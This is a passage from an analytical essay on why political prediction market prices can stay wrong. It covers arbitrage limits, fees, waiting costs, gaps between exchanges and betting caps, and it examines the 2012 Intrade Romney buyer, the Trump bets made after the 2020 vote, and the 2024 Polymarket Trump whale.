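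Charles Manski objects that prices reflect risk tolerance and available funds as well as beliefs, according to Stershic and Gujral's *Arbitrage in Political Prediction Markets* (2020). If traders stake everything on whichever side looks underpriced, as in his model, profit-seeking traders with $80 million would bet against any price above the correct one of 50 cents. The price would stay at 50 cents even if the partisan money tripled from $20 million to $60 million. It would rise only if the partisans had more than $80 million, and would reach 56 cents if they had $100 million.

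The two models differ only in how cautious traders are, and a rich trader can be less cautious about a given bet. W in the formula is a trader's total wealth, including money kept off the exchange. A single fund with $10 billion that knew the true chance was 50% would keep the error from $60 million of partisan money below a fifth of a percentage point. The wealth-weighted model therefore predicts large errors only if something keeps wealthy profit-seeking traders out of the market or limits how much they can bet.

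Prices can also be wrong without any partisans. The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed that when traders start with different opinions and have limited money, prices move too little in response to news. Suppose traders have equal budgets, stake everything as in Manski's model, and start with opinions spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The price starts at 50 cents. News then triples the odds of the event, so someone who thought it 50% likely now thinks it 75% likely. The price rises only to 63 cents. At a higher price, each dollar buys fewer Yes contracts and more No contracts, so Yes needs more buyers for the two sides to balance. The extra buyers were pessimistic before the news and won't pay 75 cents. The wealth-weighted average of traders' beliefs also falls short of 75%, at 68%.

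Underreaction therefore compresses prices toward 50%, as the favourite–longshot bias does.

### Risk, fees and waiting

Economists call the obstacles to correcting a wrong price "limits to arbitrage," after a 1997 article by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny about professional traders who invest other people's money. If such a trader bets against a wrong price and the error grows, his clients see a loss and may withdraw their money. He then has to close the bet when it is most attractive, so traders may correct prices least when the error is largest.

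Prediction markets avoid part of this problem. Traders generally pay for a contract in full, so a price move cannot trigger a demand for more cash, and the contract settles at $1 or nothing on a fairly predictable date. Rothschild and Pennock (2012), in *The Extent of Price Misalignment in Prediction Markets*, contrast this with companies whose shares trade at different prices on two exchanges. In those cases, the gap can last for years, and demands for more cash can wipe out a trader who bet that it would close. However, a fund's clients can still lose patience before election day.

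The larger risk in a prediction market is losing the bet. Someone who buys No at 44 cents when it is worth 50 expects to earn 6 cents, but she will either gain 56 cents or lose 44. She would need about 190 independent bets of this kind to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead, and a presidential election provides only one. Betting on many states in the same election helps little because their results move together. She also can't be sure that No is worth 50 cents, because people buying Yes at 56 cents may know something she doesn't, and she can't find out before the election whether they do.

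Fees create a range of prices that nobody gains by correcting. PredictIt took 10% of the profit on each winning contract. If an event's true chance was 50%, a buyer of Yes could expect to profit only if Yes was below about 47 cents, and a buyer of No only if Yes was above about 53. A three-point partisan tilt could have lasted until the election because nobody could expect to profit by betting against it. On Kalshi, the fee for takers (traders who accept an existing offer) made the range for the same event about 48 to 52 cents.

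PredictIt's fee was a bigger obstacle to correcting prices in contests with many candidates. On 6 April 2016, according to Stershic and Gujral, traders there were bidding a total of $1.21 for eight presidential candidates, of whom at most one could win. Someone who sold one contract on each would collect $1.21 and owe at most $1, a sure profit of 21 cents. But PredictIt charged its fee on the profit from each contract without deducting losses on the others. The seller would pay the fee on at least seven contracts, which would cut the guaranteed profit to 9.1 cents. When bids totalled less than about $1.11, selling equal numbers of contracts on every candidate earned nothing. Stershic and Gujral suggest charging the fee on the profit from the whole set, which would make it worthwhile for traders to keep selling until the bids totalled $1.

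Waiting is costly too, because money in a contract can't earn a return elsewhere. Suppose an event has a true probability q, its contract settles in T years, and traders require a yearly return of r. Someone who thinks the price p is too high can buy No for 1 − p, and will receive on average 1 − q. She gains enough to justify the wait only if

(1 − q) / (1 − p) > (1 + r)^T

Setting the two sides equal gives the highest price that can stand uncorrected:

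p = 1 − (1 − q) / (1 + r)^T

If an event has a 2% chance of happening, the market resolves in two years, and traders require a 10% annual return, the highest price that can last is p = 1 − 0.98/1.21, or 19 cents. A reader who took that price as a probability would think the event more than nine times as likely as it is. By the same reasoning, applied to traders buying Yes, the lowest price that can last is q/(1 + r)^T. The table gives both limits at a required annual return of 10%, ignoring fees and risk.

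| True probability | One month to wait | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0–2.8¢ | 1.8–10.9¢ | 1.7–19.0¢ |
| 20% | 19.8–20.6¢ | 18.2–27.3¢ | 16.5–33.9¢ |
| 50% | 49.6–50.4¢ | 45.5–54.5¢ | 41.3–58.7¢ |
| 80% | 79.4–80.2¢ | 72.7–81.8¢ | 66.1–83.5¢ |
| 98% | 97.2–98.0¢ | 89.1–98.2¢ | 81.0–98.3¢ |

Unlikely events can be most overpriced, and likely ones most underpriced, when traders face a long wait for the payout, so prices can be compressed toward 50% even without partisans. In a close race, the price can be off by the same amount in either direction, and partisans who don't mind the wait could determine where in that range it settles. Two years before an election with even odds, a one-sided crowd could push the price from 50 cents to almost 59 before trading against it became worthwhile for anyone. One month before, the same crowd could move it by less than half a cent.

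Interest on positions narrows the range. If an exchange pays a yearly rate i on the money a trader has staked, (1 + r)^T in the formula becomes (1 + r)^T − (1 + i)^T + 1. At 4% interest, the ceiling for the 2% event falls from 19 cents to about 13. If the interest matches the return traders require, they lose nothing by waiting and the range disappears. Traders can also shorten the wait by selling early, but this helps only if the price has moved back by then.

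### What happens when traders get their money back sooner

A change in PredictIt's rules shows how much waiting for a payout matters. Until October 2015, someone who sold every candidate had to put up money for each contract separately, as though all the bets could lose at once. A trader selling the eight candidates above would have tied up $6.79 for seven months to earn 9.1 cents. PredictIt then began to require only the most a trader could lose across the whole set, and released the rest immediately. Stershic and Gujral estimated that the profit available from selling every candidate fell by 55 cents per set after the change, adjusting for trading volume and the number of candidates. Their estimate compares the periods before and after a single date, so it could include the effects of other changes, but the fall was abrupt in all three of the main presidential markets they plotted.

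The candidates' prices still added up to more than $1 afterwards. But by December 2015, selling contracts on every candidate in either of the two nomination markets was mostly no longer profitable after fees. This is what we would expect if waiting had caused the largest errors and the 10% fee kept traders from correcting the rest.

Polymarket provides a comparison within a single exchange. It runs a separate Yes/No contract for each possible winner of a contest. In a three-way race between A, B and C, a trader who holds No on A and No on B receives $1 if either of them wins and $2 if C wins, the same as if she held $1 in cash and a Yes on C. Polymarket lets traders instantly exchange the two No contracts for the cash and the Yes, but not the reverse. If the Yes prices in a contest add up to more than $1, a trader can buy the No contracts, convert them and have her money back within seconds.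 If they add up to less than $1, she has to buy every Yes and wait for the result.

Traders made far more money from errors they could correct by converting than from errors in the other direction. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, examined 259 million trades on events listed up to the end of 2025. They estimated that traders made $1.086 million by converting and $32,000 by buying complete sets and waiting. In separate order-book records from April and May 2026, errors that traders could correct by converting were much rarer than errors in the other direction, and limited evidence on duration suggests that they ended sooner. The traders and the contracts were the same in both cases, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the difference. The two kinds of error might still differ in other ways, such as how often buyers cause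 them.

The sums are small for an exchange whose presidential contract alone drew billions. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, 2025), which also includes profits from inconsistencies between related markets, estimates that traders extracted about $40 million from Polymarket.

Pricing errors disappear quickly in markets on basketball games, which settle within hours. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) covers 3,042 markets on 173 games over one month. It reports only seven occasions during play when a trader could make a sure profit within a single market, and these lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. Contracts on the winner and on the margin of victory had inconsistent prices more often, 290 times, mostly when a late score moved one price before the other. The small quantities on offer at each price limited how much traders could earn by correcting these errors.

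This comparison makes sports markets look a little better than they should. Polymarket matches orders for Yes and No in one order book, so the two prices of a single contract stay consistent almost automatically, while keeping eight candidates' prices consistent takes traders who watch all eight. Every result so far also concerns strict arbitrage, where the profit is certain. If a cost stops traders from taking a sure profit, it should also stop them from betting against a partisan crowd, which can lose them money. But quick arbitrage does not show that the resulting prices are right, because Trump at 60 cents and Harris at 40 are consistent with each other whatever the true chance is.

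### Gaps between exchanges

When two exchanges price the same contract differently, at least one price is wrong. On the afternoon of 3 October 2012, a trader could buy Mitt Romney's contract on Betfair for 19.6 cents and sell it on Intrade for 29.8. Rothschild and Pennock estimated that such a trade typically cost about 3 cents per dollar of payout, and at most 6 for a small investor. Barack Obama's prices on the two exchanges differed by more than 6 points on over half the days in September 2012.

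Rothschild and Pennock exploited the gap themselves to see whether traders would then close it. On eight days they bought a contract on one exchange and sold the same contract on the other. They put in $3,686 at an expected return of 6.4% over about three months, equivalent to 28% a year. The gap did not close. When they bought everything on offer at the best price on Intrade, new offers at that price appeared within minutes. The widest gap they recorded came at midnight after their last trade. Other traders were evidently willing to keep trading at prices out of line with those on the other exchange, and in larger amounts than the order book showed.

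The profit was too small to attract large investors such as hedge funds. Rothschild and Pennock estimated that someone could have earned $15,000 to $20,000 over the last few months of the campaign. A small investor would have needed accounts in two currencies and enough trust in both companies to leave money with them. Few people seem to have had accounts on both exchanges. Distrust of the companies was reasonable, since Intrade stopped trading the following March.

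By 2024 there was much more money in political markets, but the barriers between exchanges remained. US residents could not legally use Betfair, and Polymarket's offshore exchange barred them. Someone who bought Trump on one exchange and sold him on another had to fund both positions in full until the election, because neither exchange recognised the other's contract as an offset. These barriers still exist. Polymarket now runs a US app under the same rules as Kalshi alongside its offshore crypto exchange, according to an industry survey by the American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2026).

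*Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) compared Trump's chance of winning across three exchanges (Polymarket, Betfair and Kalshi) and six bookmakers every five minutes from January to November 2024. The highest and lowest figures differed by 6.2 percentage points on average.

That number overstates the disagreement. Bookmakers build their profit into the odds, so the implied chances of all the candidates add up to more than 100%, and Aktuğ and Torul did not remove this margin. One bookmaker, Everygame, changed its odds in only about 0.1% of five-minute intervals, so some of the measured gap came from comparing a current price with an old one. A trader could not profit from either problem.

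A broader comparison, *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026), found smaller gaps. It matched equivalent contracts among more than 100,000 events on ten platforms. About 6% of events appeared on more than one platform, and prices for equivalent contracts differed by 2–4% on average after trading costs. Traders can also find it hard to tell whether two contracts are equivalent. Kalshi's contract on New York's highest temperature used a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's used one at LaGuardia Airport, so someone who bought Yes on one and No on the other could lose both bets. Election contracts rarely differ so plainly, but they can have different rules for a disputed result or a candidate's death.

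Exchanges can agree on a wrong price if one copies another. Aktuğ and Torul estimated how much each platform contributed to the lasting movements in Trump's price during the final month, and attributed 44% to Polymarket and 41% to Kalshi. These estimates bear on whether Kalshi's heavy traders set the price or followed one set elsewhere, which Kalshi's own trading records could not show. But the uncertainty range for Kalshi's share runs from under 1% to 42%, so either is possible. If the other exchanges mostly followed Polymarket, a partisan error there would have spread to all of them, and the gaps between their prices would have been small.

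### Why gaps can widen as the vote approaches

If gaps persist because trading on them ties up money, they should shrink as an election approaches. A sure profit of 3 cents on a 97-cent outlay returns 3% if the trader has to wait a year, but 44% a year if the wait is only a month. Traders who would ignore that profit a year before the election should therefore be willing to trade for it in the final month.

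The evidence is mixed on whether price gaps between platforms narrow as an election approaches. Aktuğ and Torul found that the average gap fell from 7.2 points before Kalshi opened its election market on 4 October to 4.2 points in the last month before the vote. They can't say whether the new exchange or the approaching vote was responsible. In 2012, however, Rothschild and Pennock saw the gap between Intrade and Betfair grow toward election day. Clinton and Huang, who followed Kalshi, Polymarket, PredictIt and the Iowa market in 2024, found that arbitrage opportunities peaked in the final two weeks.

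The two findings from 2024 may be compatible. Aktuğ and Torul compared the size of the gap in the last month with its size in the whole period before, using platforms that included bookmakers but not PredictIt or Iowa. Clinton and Huang looked for opportunities to profit from gaps between four exchanges near the end of the campaign. Gaps could have been smaller in October than in summer and still become more frequent in the last two weeks.

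Clinton and Huang also found that the prices of Trump and Harris did not add up to $1 on 62 of the last 65 days, as Good Authority reports. That figure overstates the problem, because even a total of $1.01 counts, and on most exchanges fees would absorb a one-cent profit. The late peak is more informative. By then waiting for the payout cost traders almost nothing, so something else must have held them back. They may have reached their position limits or been unable to move money between exchanges as fast as prices were changing. One-sided bets may also have been arriving faster than traders could offset them, as people worried about partisan betting would expect. Clinton and Huang's count cannot distinguish between these explanations.

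Clinton and Huang did find a sign that attention made prices more volatile. The national presidential contracts were relatively accurate, but their prices often rose one day and fell back the next, and by this standard they were less efficient than obscure contracts. The researchers suggest that traders overreacted to news and then corrected themselves. These short-lived errors matter less to a forecaster than a lasting bias would, and the reversals indicate that some traders were willing to trade against the surges.

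Stershic and Gujral report a related pattern on PredictIt during the 2016 election cycle, where days with ten times the trading volume had about 2.4 cents more arbitrage profit available per set of contracts. More trading did not make prices more consistent, perhaps because much of it came from novices, or because experienced traders had already reached the $850 limit. But the effect is small for a tenfold increase in volume, and each additional candidate in the market had a larger effect, 3.7 cents.

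Attention to a big result can also leave obscure contracts less accurately priced, because profit-seeking traders may correct the prominent prices first. On the night of the New Hampshire primary in January 2012, Rothschild and Pennock found that for a few minutes a trader on Intrade could buy contracts on every candidate to finish second for a total of 59 cents, although one of them was certain to pay $1. People were watching the more prominent contracts and had neglected these.

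### Do position limits help?

Besides its $850 limit, PredictIt admitted at most 5,000 traders to each contract. The Iowa market's $500 limit was even tighter because it covered a trader's whole account. Stershic and Gujral found distorted prices almost entirely on PredictIt, which suggests that such limits are not enough on their own to distort prices. The table counts the days on which the candidates' estimated bid prices added up to well over $1.

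| Market | Days covered | Total above $1.05 | Total above $1.10 | Total above $1.20 | Profit above 5¢ after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredictIt, 2016 president | 782 | 717 | 640 | 433 | 491 |
| PredictIt, 2016 Republican nominee | 664 | 527 | 479 | 391 | 407 |
| PredictIt, 2020 president (to January 2020) | 462 | 397 | 289 | 0 | 28 |
| Iowa, 2016 president | 707 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Iowa, 2016 Republican nominee | 176 | 23 | 7 | 0 | 23 |

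Iowa's cap barely restricted arbitrage. A trader there could buy a complete set of contracts from the exchange for $1 and sell them separately for more. She then held no contracts, so her whole allowance was free for the next trade. PredictIt's traders had to keep their contracts until they closed the position or the market settled, so each could correct only $850 worth of error per contract. PredictIt's limit was one of several causes of the difference between the exchanges, since Iowa also charged no fee on profits, priced contracts in tenths of a cent, and listed only four Republican candidates and a "rest of field" contract, while PredictIt listed 21 candidates. Public attention can't explain the difference, because traders on both exchanges were betting on the same presidential race.

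Completing a set does not help a trader who thinks one candidate is overpriced. She has to hold her bet until the price moves or the election settles it, and the cap applies in full. Suppose PredictIt's price for a candidate was 55 cents and the true chance was 50%. With $850 she could buy about 1,890 No contracts at 45 cents. Her expected profit would be $94, or about $42 after the 10% fee, and few people would study an election closely for that amount.

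A cap restricts rich partisans too, so its effect on the price depends on who the rich traders are. In the earlier example, profit-seeking traders have $80 million and believe the probability is 50%, partisans have $20 million and believe it is 80%, and the price is 56 cents. We can now add an $850 cap to this example.

- If the profit-seeking money belongs to 1,000 people and the partisan money to 20,000, the cap lets the first group stake only $850,000 in total. Most partisans want to bet less than $850 anyway. The price rises to about 77 cents.
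- If the partisan money all belongs to one person, the cap reduces that person to $850 and the price falls to almost exactly 50 cents.

Kalshi's 2024 records look more like the first case, since partisan betting there was strongest among small accounts. A betting cap like PredictIt's would probably have kept more money from price-correcting traders out of Kalshi than money from partisans.

The best evidence in favour of caps is Clinton and Huang's finding that favourites were correct 93% of the time on PredictIt, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. But according to their revised summary, PredictIt's figure is based on its prices on the eve of the election, while the other two are averages across all active political markets. Prices generally become more accurate as the result approaches, so the comparison favours PredictIt.

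The exchanges' different mixes of questions could alone produce a spread of that size. Suppose every exchange picks the right outcome in 93% of markets on who will win an election and in 60% of markets on more unusual questions. An exchange that lists only the first kind scores 93%. One with 55% of the first kind scores 78%, and one with about 20% scores 67%. These proportions are invented, but the real mix varies and is changing. ACDC found that 92% of markets on congressional races in 2024 were about who would win, compared with 55% in 2026. Raw accuracy figures could fall between those years even if the exchanges forecast winners equally well in both.

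PredictIt stayed ahead when Clinton and Huang allowed for the type of question, so its mix of questions does not explain its whole lead. But the lead does not show that the cap was responsible, because PredictIt also had different users, different fees and fewer contracts. Question type is also a coarse category, since some questions about who will win are much closer than others. The count ignores the size of the price, so an exchange can do well on it even when its candidates' prices add up to $1.15.

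A fairer test would compare capped and uncapped exchanges on the same contract at the same moment, over many elections. Until someone runs one, the case for a cap is strongest when a single very rich trader buys one candidate's contract with little regard for the price, and weakest when thousands of small bettors do.

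## Three surges of one-sided money in US elections

In 2012, one trader bet nearly $7 million on Mitt Romney on Intrade and lost all of it. In the weeks after the November 2020 vote, bettors on several exchanges kept paying 8 to 15 cents for contracts on a Donald Trump win, although he had already lost. In 2024, another trader built a position of more than $30 million on Trump on Polymarket. In all three cases, other traders could see the prices and bet against them.

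### The Romney buyer of 2012

Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, followed this trader, whom they call trader B, through Intrade's account records, which identify him only by number. He bought Romney contracts and sold Barack Obama contracts, held almost all of them to the end, and lost $6,882,186. He supplied about a quarter of all the money bet on Romney over two years, and a third of the money bet on Romney in the last two weeks.

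For the last few months of the campaign, Obama's contract cost 5 to 10 points less on Intrade than on Betfair. The best evidence that trader B contributed to this gap is Intrade's order book on the afternoon of election day. It held bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30% of their face value, and offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71%. Each contract paid $10, so these orders required only about $200,000. But anyone trying to push Obama's price above 71% first had to buy all of those Obama contracts.

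Obama's price rose on Betfair that evening but stayed near 70 on Intrade. At 7:30pm Eastern time, clearing the remaining offers on Intrade would have cost just over $100,000, but traders had no way to send new money there at short notice. Some traded against trader B with money they already had on Intrade, and he spent more than $375,000 over the next 90 minutes to hold the price. When he stopped at 9pm, Obama's price quickly jumped to Betfair's level. The gap reopened when he returned about an hour later with bids for Romney at a much lower price.

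The gap closed when he left and reopened when he returned, so he almost certainly caused it that evening. The gap in the previous months is harder to attribute to him, because most of the money on Romney came from other people.

Opposing money arrived, but not fast enough. Intrade's three most profitable traders all bet mainly on Obama and earned $1.4 million between them, about a fifth of what trader B lost. The people betting against trader B also needed more capital than he did. If he paid an average of 35 cents per dollar of payout (an assumed figure), the other side had to put up about $12.8 million to win his $6.9 million.

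Rothschild and Sethi considered several motives. Trader B was not exploiting the gap between exchanges, because he bought Romney contracts where they were more expensive. He may have been confident of Romney's chances, but then he should have preferred Betfair's lower price, unless he had trouble opening an account there. He could also have been insuring other investments. In 2004, share prices had risen and fallen with George W. Bush's chances, so someone betting against shares might have bought Romney contracts as protection. But in 2012, shares fell slightly when Obama did badly in the first debate, so this insurance would not have worked.

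The remaining explanation was manipulation, which Rothschild and Sethi thought likely but not proven. A respectable price for Romney might have encouraged donors to keep giving and supporters to vote, and $7 million was a small sum compared with the more than $2.6 billion spent on the 2012 presidential race. Trader B also withdrew his orders almost exactly when polls closed in Colorado, the last swing state.

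Some of his behaviour fits this explanation less well. He resumed buying about an hour after voting ended in the swing states, when he could no longer affect turnout there. In about three-quarters of his trading, other people accepted offers he had posted, which is also how a patient buyer gets a good price.

### Bets on Trump after the 2020 vote

The major US news organisations declared Joe Biden the winner on 7 November 2020. Trump claimed fraud and filed dozens of lawsuits, almost all of which failed. The table shows some of the prices that followed. The PredictIt prices come from *Evidence of Prediction Market Inefficiency From PredictIt's 2020 U.S. Presidential Election Markets* (Singh, 2022) and Florida Politics' *On prediction markets, Donald Trump supporters are still betting on him*.

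| Contract | Exchange | Price | What traders knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden wins Georgia | PredictIt, 22 November | 88¢ | Georgia had certified Biden's win |
| Biden wins Michigan | PredictIt, 22 November | 90¢ | News organisations had called the state on 4 November |
| Trump wins by 280 or more electoral votes | PredictIt, 22 November | 8¢ | Biden led by 306 to 232 |
| Trump wins the popular vote | PredictIt, November | 8¢ | Trump trailed by 5.9 million votes |
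| Trump does not win | Augur, after 11 December | 88¢ | The Supreme Court had rejected his challenge |

PredictIt's rules gave people little reason to correct these prices. The site charged a 10% fee on profits and a 5% fee on withdrawals. A newcomer who put the maximum $850 on Biden in Georgia at 88 cents and withdrew the money after he won would have gained about $57. Above about 94 cents, a newcomer would have lost money even on a bet that was certain to win. One bettor reached the limit in several PredictIt markets and still had only a few thousand dollars at stake, according to a comment in the LessWrong discussion *2020 election prediction markets versus polling modeling*.

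But prices were similar on exchanges without such caps. A contract on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX implied a 14.2% chance that Trump would be president in February 2021, according to the same discussion. A commenter on *Ongoing free money at PredictIt*, another LessWrong post, put Betfair's figure at around 10%.

Vitalik Buterin, who helped create the Ethereum blockchain, gives the most detailed account of betting against Trump in an essay that HackerNoon republished as *How to predict market behaviour based on elections*. He used Augur, an Ethereum-based market with no limit on stakes. A contract that paid $1 if Trump lost stayed near 85 cents for more than a month after the election. Buterin bet $2,000 before the vote, raised his stake to $308,249 afterwards, and made a profit of $56,803.

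His money did not bring the price to where he thought it should be, because Trump's backers needed only about $60,000 to offset it. When a contract against Trump trades at 85 cents, the buyer puts up 85 cents and Trump's backer puts up 15. At that price, each dollar from partisans backing a hopeless candidate offsets more than five dollars from the traders trying to correct the price.

Buterin had expected to learn why so few others were paying 85 cents for contracts that were almost certain to pay a dollar. The ordinary risk of losing a bet cannot explain it. At that price, a trader with log utility who gave Trump a 2% chance would put 87% of her wealth into contracts against him. She would put only 11% into a contract worth 50 cents and priced at 44. An ordinary return for waiting to be paid cannot explain it either. If traders wanted 10% a year, a worthless contract with two months to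 run should have cost under 2 cents.

Buterin considered four other explanations:

- **Fear that the system would fail.** Augur's software might have broken, or Trump supporters might have corrupted the vote that decides its results. Buterin doubted that this mattered much, because a contract that would pay if Augur declared the market invalid stayed below 2 cents, and anyone expecting an attack could have bought it for a possible fifty-fold gain. But that price only measures fear of one kind of failure. It would not reflect fear of theft or of a false result in Trump's favour.
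- **Tied-up capital.** Buterin did not want to sell his ether, Ethereum's currency, so he borrowed against it and had to lock up about $1 million in total. He earned 18% on his stake in about two months but only about 6% on everything he had tied up. Allowing for a 3% chance that Augur would fail, he put his return at about 35% a year. This was still attractive, but less so to cryptocurrency investors hoping to multiply their money.
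- **Technical difficulty.** He had to pass his money through several programs, and could buy only $5,000 to $10,000 worth at a time before the price became unfavourable.
- **Excessive modesty.** Many capable people may have assumed that such an easy profit must have a catch.

Buterin came to give more weight to capital costs and modesty than he had at first. His is one trader's experience, but it shows that removing the limit on stakes fell well short of solving the problem. Few of the people who knew most about American elections used Augur, and those who did had other uses for their money.

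PredictIt's prices had moved closer to the actual result by the eve of the Electoral College vote on 14 December, about five weeks after news organisations called the race. By then, contracts against Trump in states he had won in 2016 cost up to 97 cents, according to Florida Politics' *Prediction market finally gives up on Donald Trump*.

#### Loyalty, false reports or inside knowledge?

Johnson sees these bets as displays of loyalty. Singh thinks the buyers believed false reports, since the television channel One America News Network had suggested that Trump might have won 410 electoral votes to Biden's 128, a margin of 282. On PredictIt, a Trump win by 280 or more cost 8 cents, while wins by 10–29, 30–59 and 60–99 cost 3, 4 and 5 cents. Anyone betting on the lawsuits should have thought the narrower wins more likely, because reversing a few close states would have given Trump a narrow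 win. The three narrower wins together cost 12 cents, however, so Johnson overstates the pattern in writing that most of the betting on Trump was on the landslide.

Late in November, PredictIt's price still implied about a one-in-eight chance that Trump would stay in office. In *Predicting rare events*, Sethi suggests more charitably that some buyers may have known about the effort to overturn the result, which culminated in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. If so, the price contained real information about a secret plan.

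Sethi's explanation could explain part of the price of the presidency contract, but not the 8-cent price of the popular-vote contract, because reversing the results in a few states would not have erased a national lead of 5.9 million votes. The timing also weakens the explanation. According to Singh, PredictIt settled its contracts on the winner when the Electoral College met in December, so a plan that succeeded in January would have come too late to pay. But traders in November may not have known this. A commenter on *Ongoing free money at PredictIt* asked whether payment would have to wait until 20 January or later.

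Partisan betting, driven by loyalty and false belief, explains the whole set of prices better than inside knowledge does. Of the three surges, this one gives the clearest evidence that partisans can keep a price wrong for weeks, because the result was all but settled while they were buying.

### The Trump buyer of 2024

From 7 October to 5 November 2024, Trump's price averaged 59.5 cents on Polymarket. Crane and Strumpf calculate that this was 2.4 points higher than on Kalshi and one to two points higher than on Betfair and at the bookmakers. During that period, one trader using several Polymarket accounts built a position on Trump that the Wall Street Journal reported at more than $30 million. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) cite $45 million and identify the trader as a French national.

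The average gap was too small to attract much arbitrage. Someone who bet on Trump on Kalshi at 57.1 cents and against him on Polymarket at 40.5 cents would have paid 97.6 cents for a guaranteed dollar. Kalshi's standard taker fee would have cut the 2.4-cent profit to about 0.7 cents, and legal barriers and tied-up money made even that hard to collect.

No one knows how much of the gap the French trader caused, and Crane and Strumpf do not try to estimate it. Polymarket's other customers may have favoured Trump anyway. The gap could also understate the trader's effect, because he would have raised prices on every platform if traders elsewhere copied Polymarket's. Aktuğ and Torul found that Polymarket led the other platforms when they compared prices every five minutes, but that Betfair led in hourly comparisons. The hourly result makes it less likely that one Polymarket buyer was driving prices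 on all the other platforms for weeks.

Crane and Strumpf do not identify who sold to him, but they show that someone who treated Kalshi's lower price as correct, and bet on Polymarket accordingly each day in the last month, would have lost 92 cents of every dollar. That loss reflects a single event, Trump's victory, so it does not prove that Polymarket's higher price was the better forecast.

Rajiv Sethi, who had studied the Intrade trader, told the Wall Street Journal that Polymarket's high Trump price probably resulted from manipulation. He withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the Polymarket trader's identity and motive were known. That trader told the Journal that he only wanted to make money. He later said he had paid for private polls asking people how they expected their neighbours to vote.

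### Three motives for the same trade

Sethi's change of mind is understandable, because a large purchase looks much the same whatever the buyer's motive. Suppose a trader spends $5 million on a candidate and raises the price from 55 to 58 cents. He may be a supporter who overrates the candidate's chances, a manipulator who wants journalists to report a rising price, or a researcher whose private polls put the chance at 70%. His purchase makes the price less accurate in the first two cases and more accurate in the third, if the polls are good.

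Other traders face the same uncertainty when deciding whether to sell to him. Suppose they had put the chance at 55%, and now think there is a one-in-four probability that the buyer knows it is 70%. Their new estimate is 0.75 × 55 + 0.25 × 70, or 58.75%. They would expect to lose money by selling at 58 cents, so the price stays there. If the buyer is in fact a partisan, his error remains in the price even though every other trader acted sensibly.

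We can learn more from how someone trades. A researcher trading for profit should buy wherever the contract is cheapest, hide the size of his order and stop when the price reaches his own estimate. A manipulator should choose the exchange that journalists watch and buy to keep the price up when people are paying attention. Trader B's visible orders on election day fit manipulation better, while the French trader's private polls fit research. But a supporter may also pay for polls, and a manipulator has good reason to claim that he only wants to make money. Winning doesn't show that a trader relied on research either, since a supporter who bets on an even race without any research wins half the time.

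### How long artificial shocks last

Exchanges reply that the motive hardly matters because other traders quickly reverse a mistaken purchase's effect on the price. Kalshi's general counsel, Rick Heaslip, says that if someone tries to manipulate a busy market, "the pricing will snap back" (Levy, 2026, *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers*). Real surges are a poor test of this claim because nobody knows what the price would have been without them. Researchers can avoid the problem by moving prices at random.

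Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, did this in 817 markets on Manifold, a site with about 10,000 active users at the time. They bet on Yes in some markets to raise the price by five percentage points, bet on No in others to lower it by five, and left the rest alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and again after 60 days.

Manifold sets prices with a formula. In each market, the site holds y Yes contracts and n No contracts, and the price of Yes is n/(n + y). When someone buys contracts, the site adds the amount spent to both y and n, then gives the buyer enough of the chosen contracts to bring y × n back to its old value. If a market starts with 1,000 of each, the price is 50%, and spending 106 units on Yes raises it to 55%. The price stays there until someone else trades, so a shock fades only if other people disagree enough to bet against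 it.

Traders moved prices back fairly quickly in the first week and more slowly after that, but the difference between the groups was still visible after 60 days. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, the effect lasts partly because some traders treat the new price as evidence. Shocks faded more in markets with more traders, more activity or a duplicate on another site that gave people an independent estimate. A second experiment, with a currency that users could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar results.

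Famous election markets have all the features that made Manifold's markets harder to move, and far more money at stake. In that respect the experiment supports Heaslip. But Rasooly and Rozzi made only one modest bet in each market, while trader B kept buying for months. Their bets were also unrelated to anything traders cared about, so the experiment cannot show what happens when thousands of supporters bet the same way.

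Earlier experiments found less lasting effects. The economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes, according to Rasooly and Rozzi. But cancelling a bet removes its direct effect on the odds, so the result mainly shows that few other bettors had followed it. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf tried a closer equivalent by making 15 bets in two related Iowa markets on the 2000 election, but that is too few to detect a small lasting effect.

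In a 2006 laboratory study of market manipulation, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter paid some participants extra if the price was high, and those participants bid more. The others became more willing to sell to them, and prices were no less accurate than in markets without manipulators. Oprea, Hanson and colleagues later asked observers to forecast from the prices in such markets, and found no evidence that manipulators made the forecasts worse. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that laboratory studies typically use a handful of markets, with students betting on abstract quantities. Such studies also leave out the obstacles that mattered in the real surges, since every participant has an account and money to trade with.

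### A simulated market with one rich trader

Smart and colleagues used a computer simulation to estimate how rich a trader must be to distort a price. They gave 100 simulated traders different budgets, different levels of caution, and imperfect signals of the true state of an election. They added one rich trader who valued the contract at 60 cents when it was worth about 50, and who never changed his mind. He needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error.

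The figure is so high because the price in their model settles near the money-weighted average of traders' valuations, as in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model. With 40% of the money and a valuation ten points too high, the rich trader moves the price by four points. The threshold therefore depends on the assumed size of his error. A partisan or manipulator willing to pay almost any price acts as if the contract were worth a full dollar, so if it is really worth 50 cents, he needs only 8% of the money to cause the same four-point error.

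Smart and colleagues call such distortions temporary, but in their mathematical analysis the error lasts as long as the trader keeps his opinion and his share of the money. They also simulated traders who partly copy the market price, as some of Manifold's users seem to have done. A little copying barely slowed the recovery from a shock, but when every trader relied entirely on the price, errors lasted longer and the price swung back and forth.

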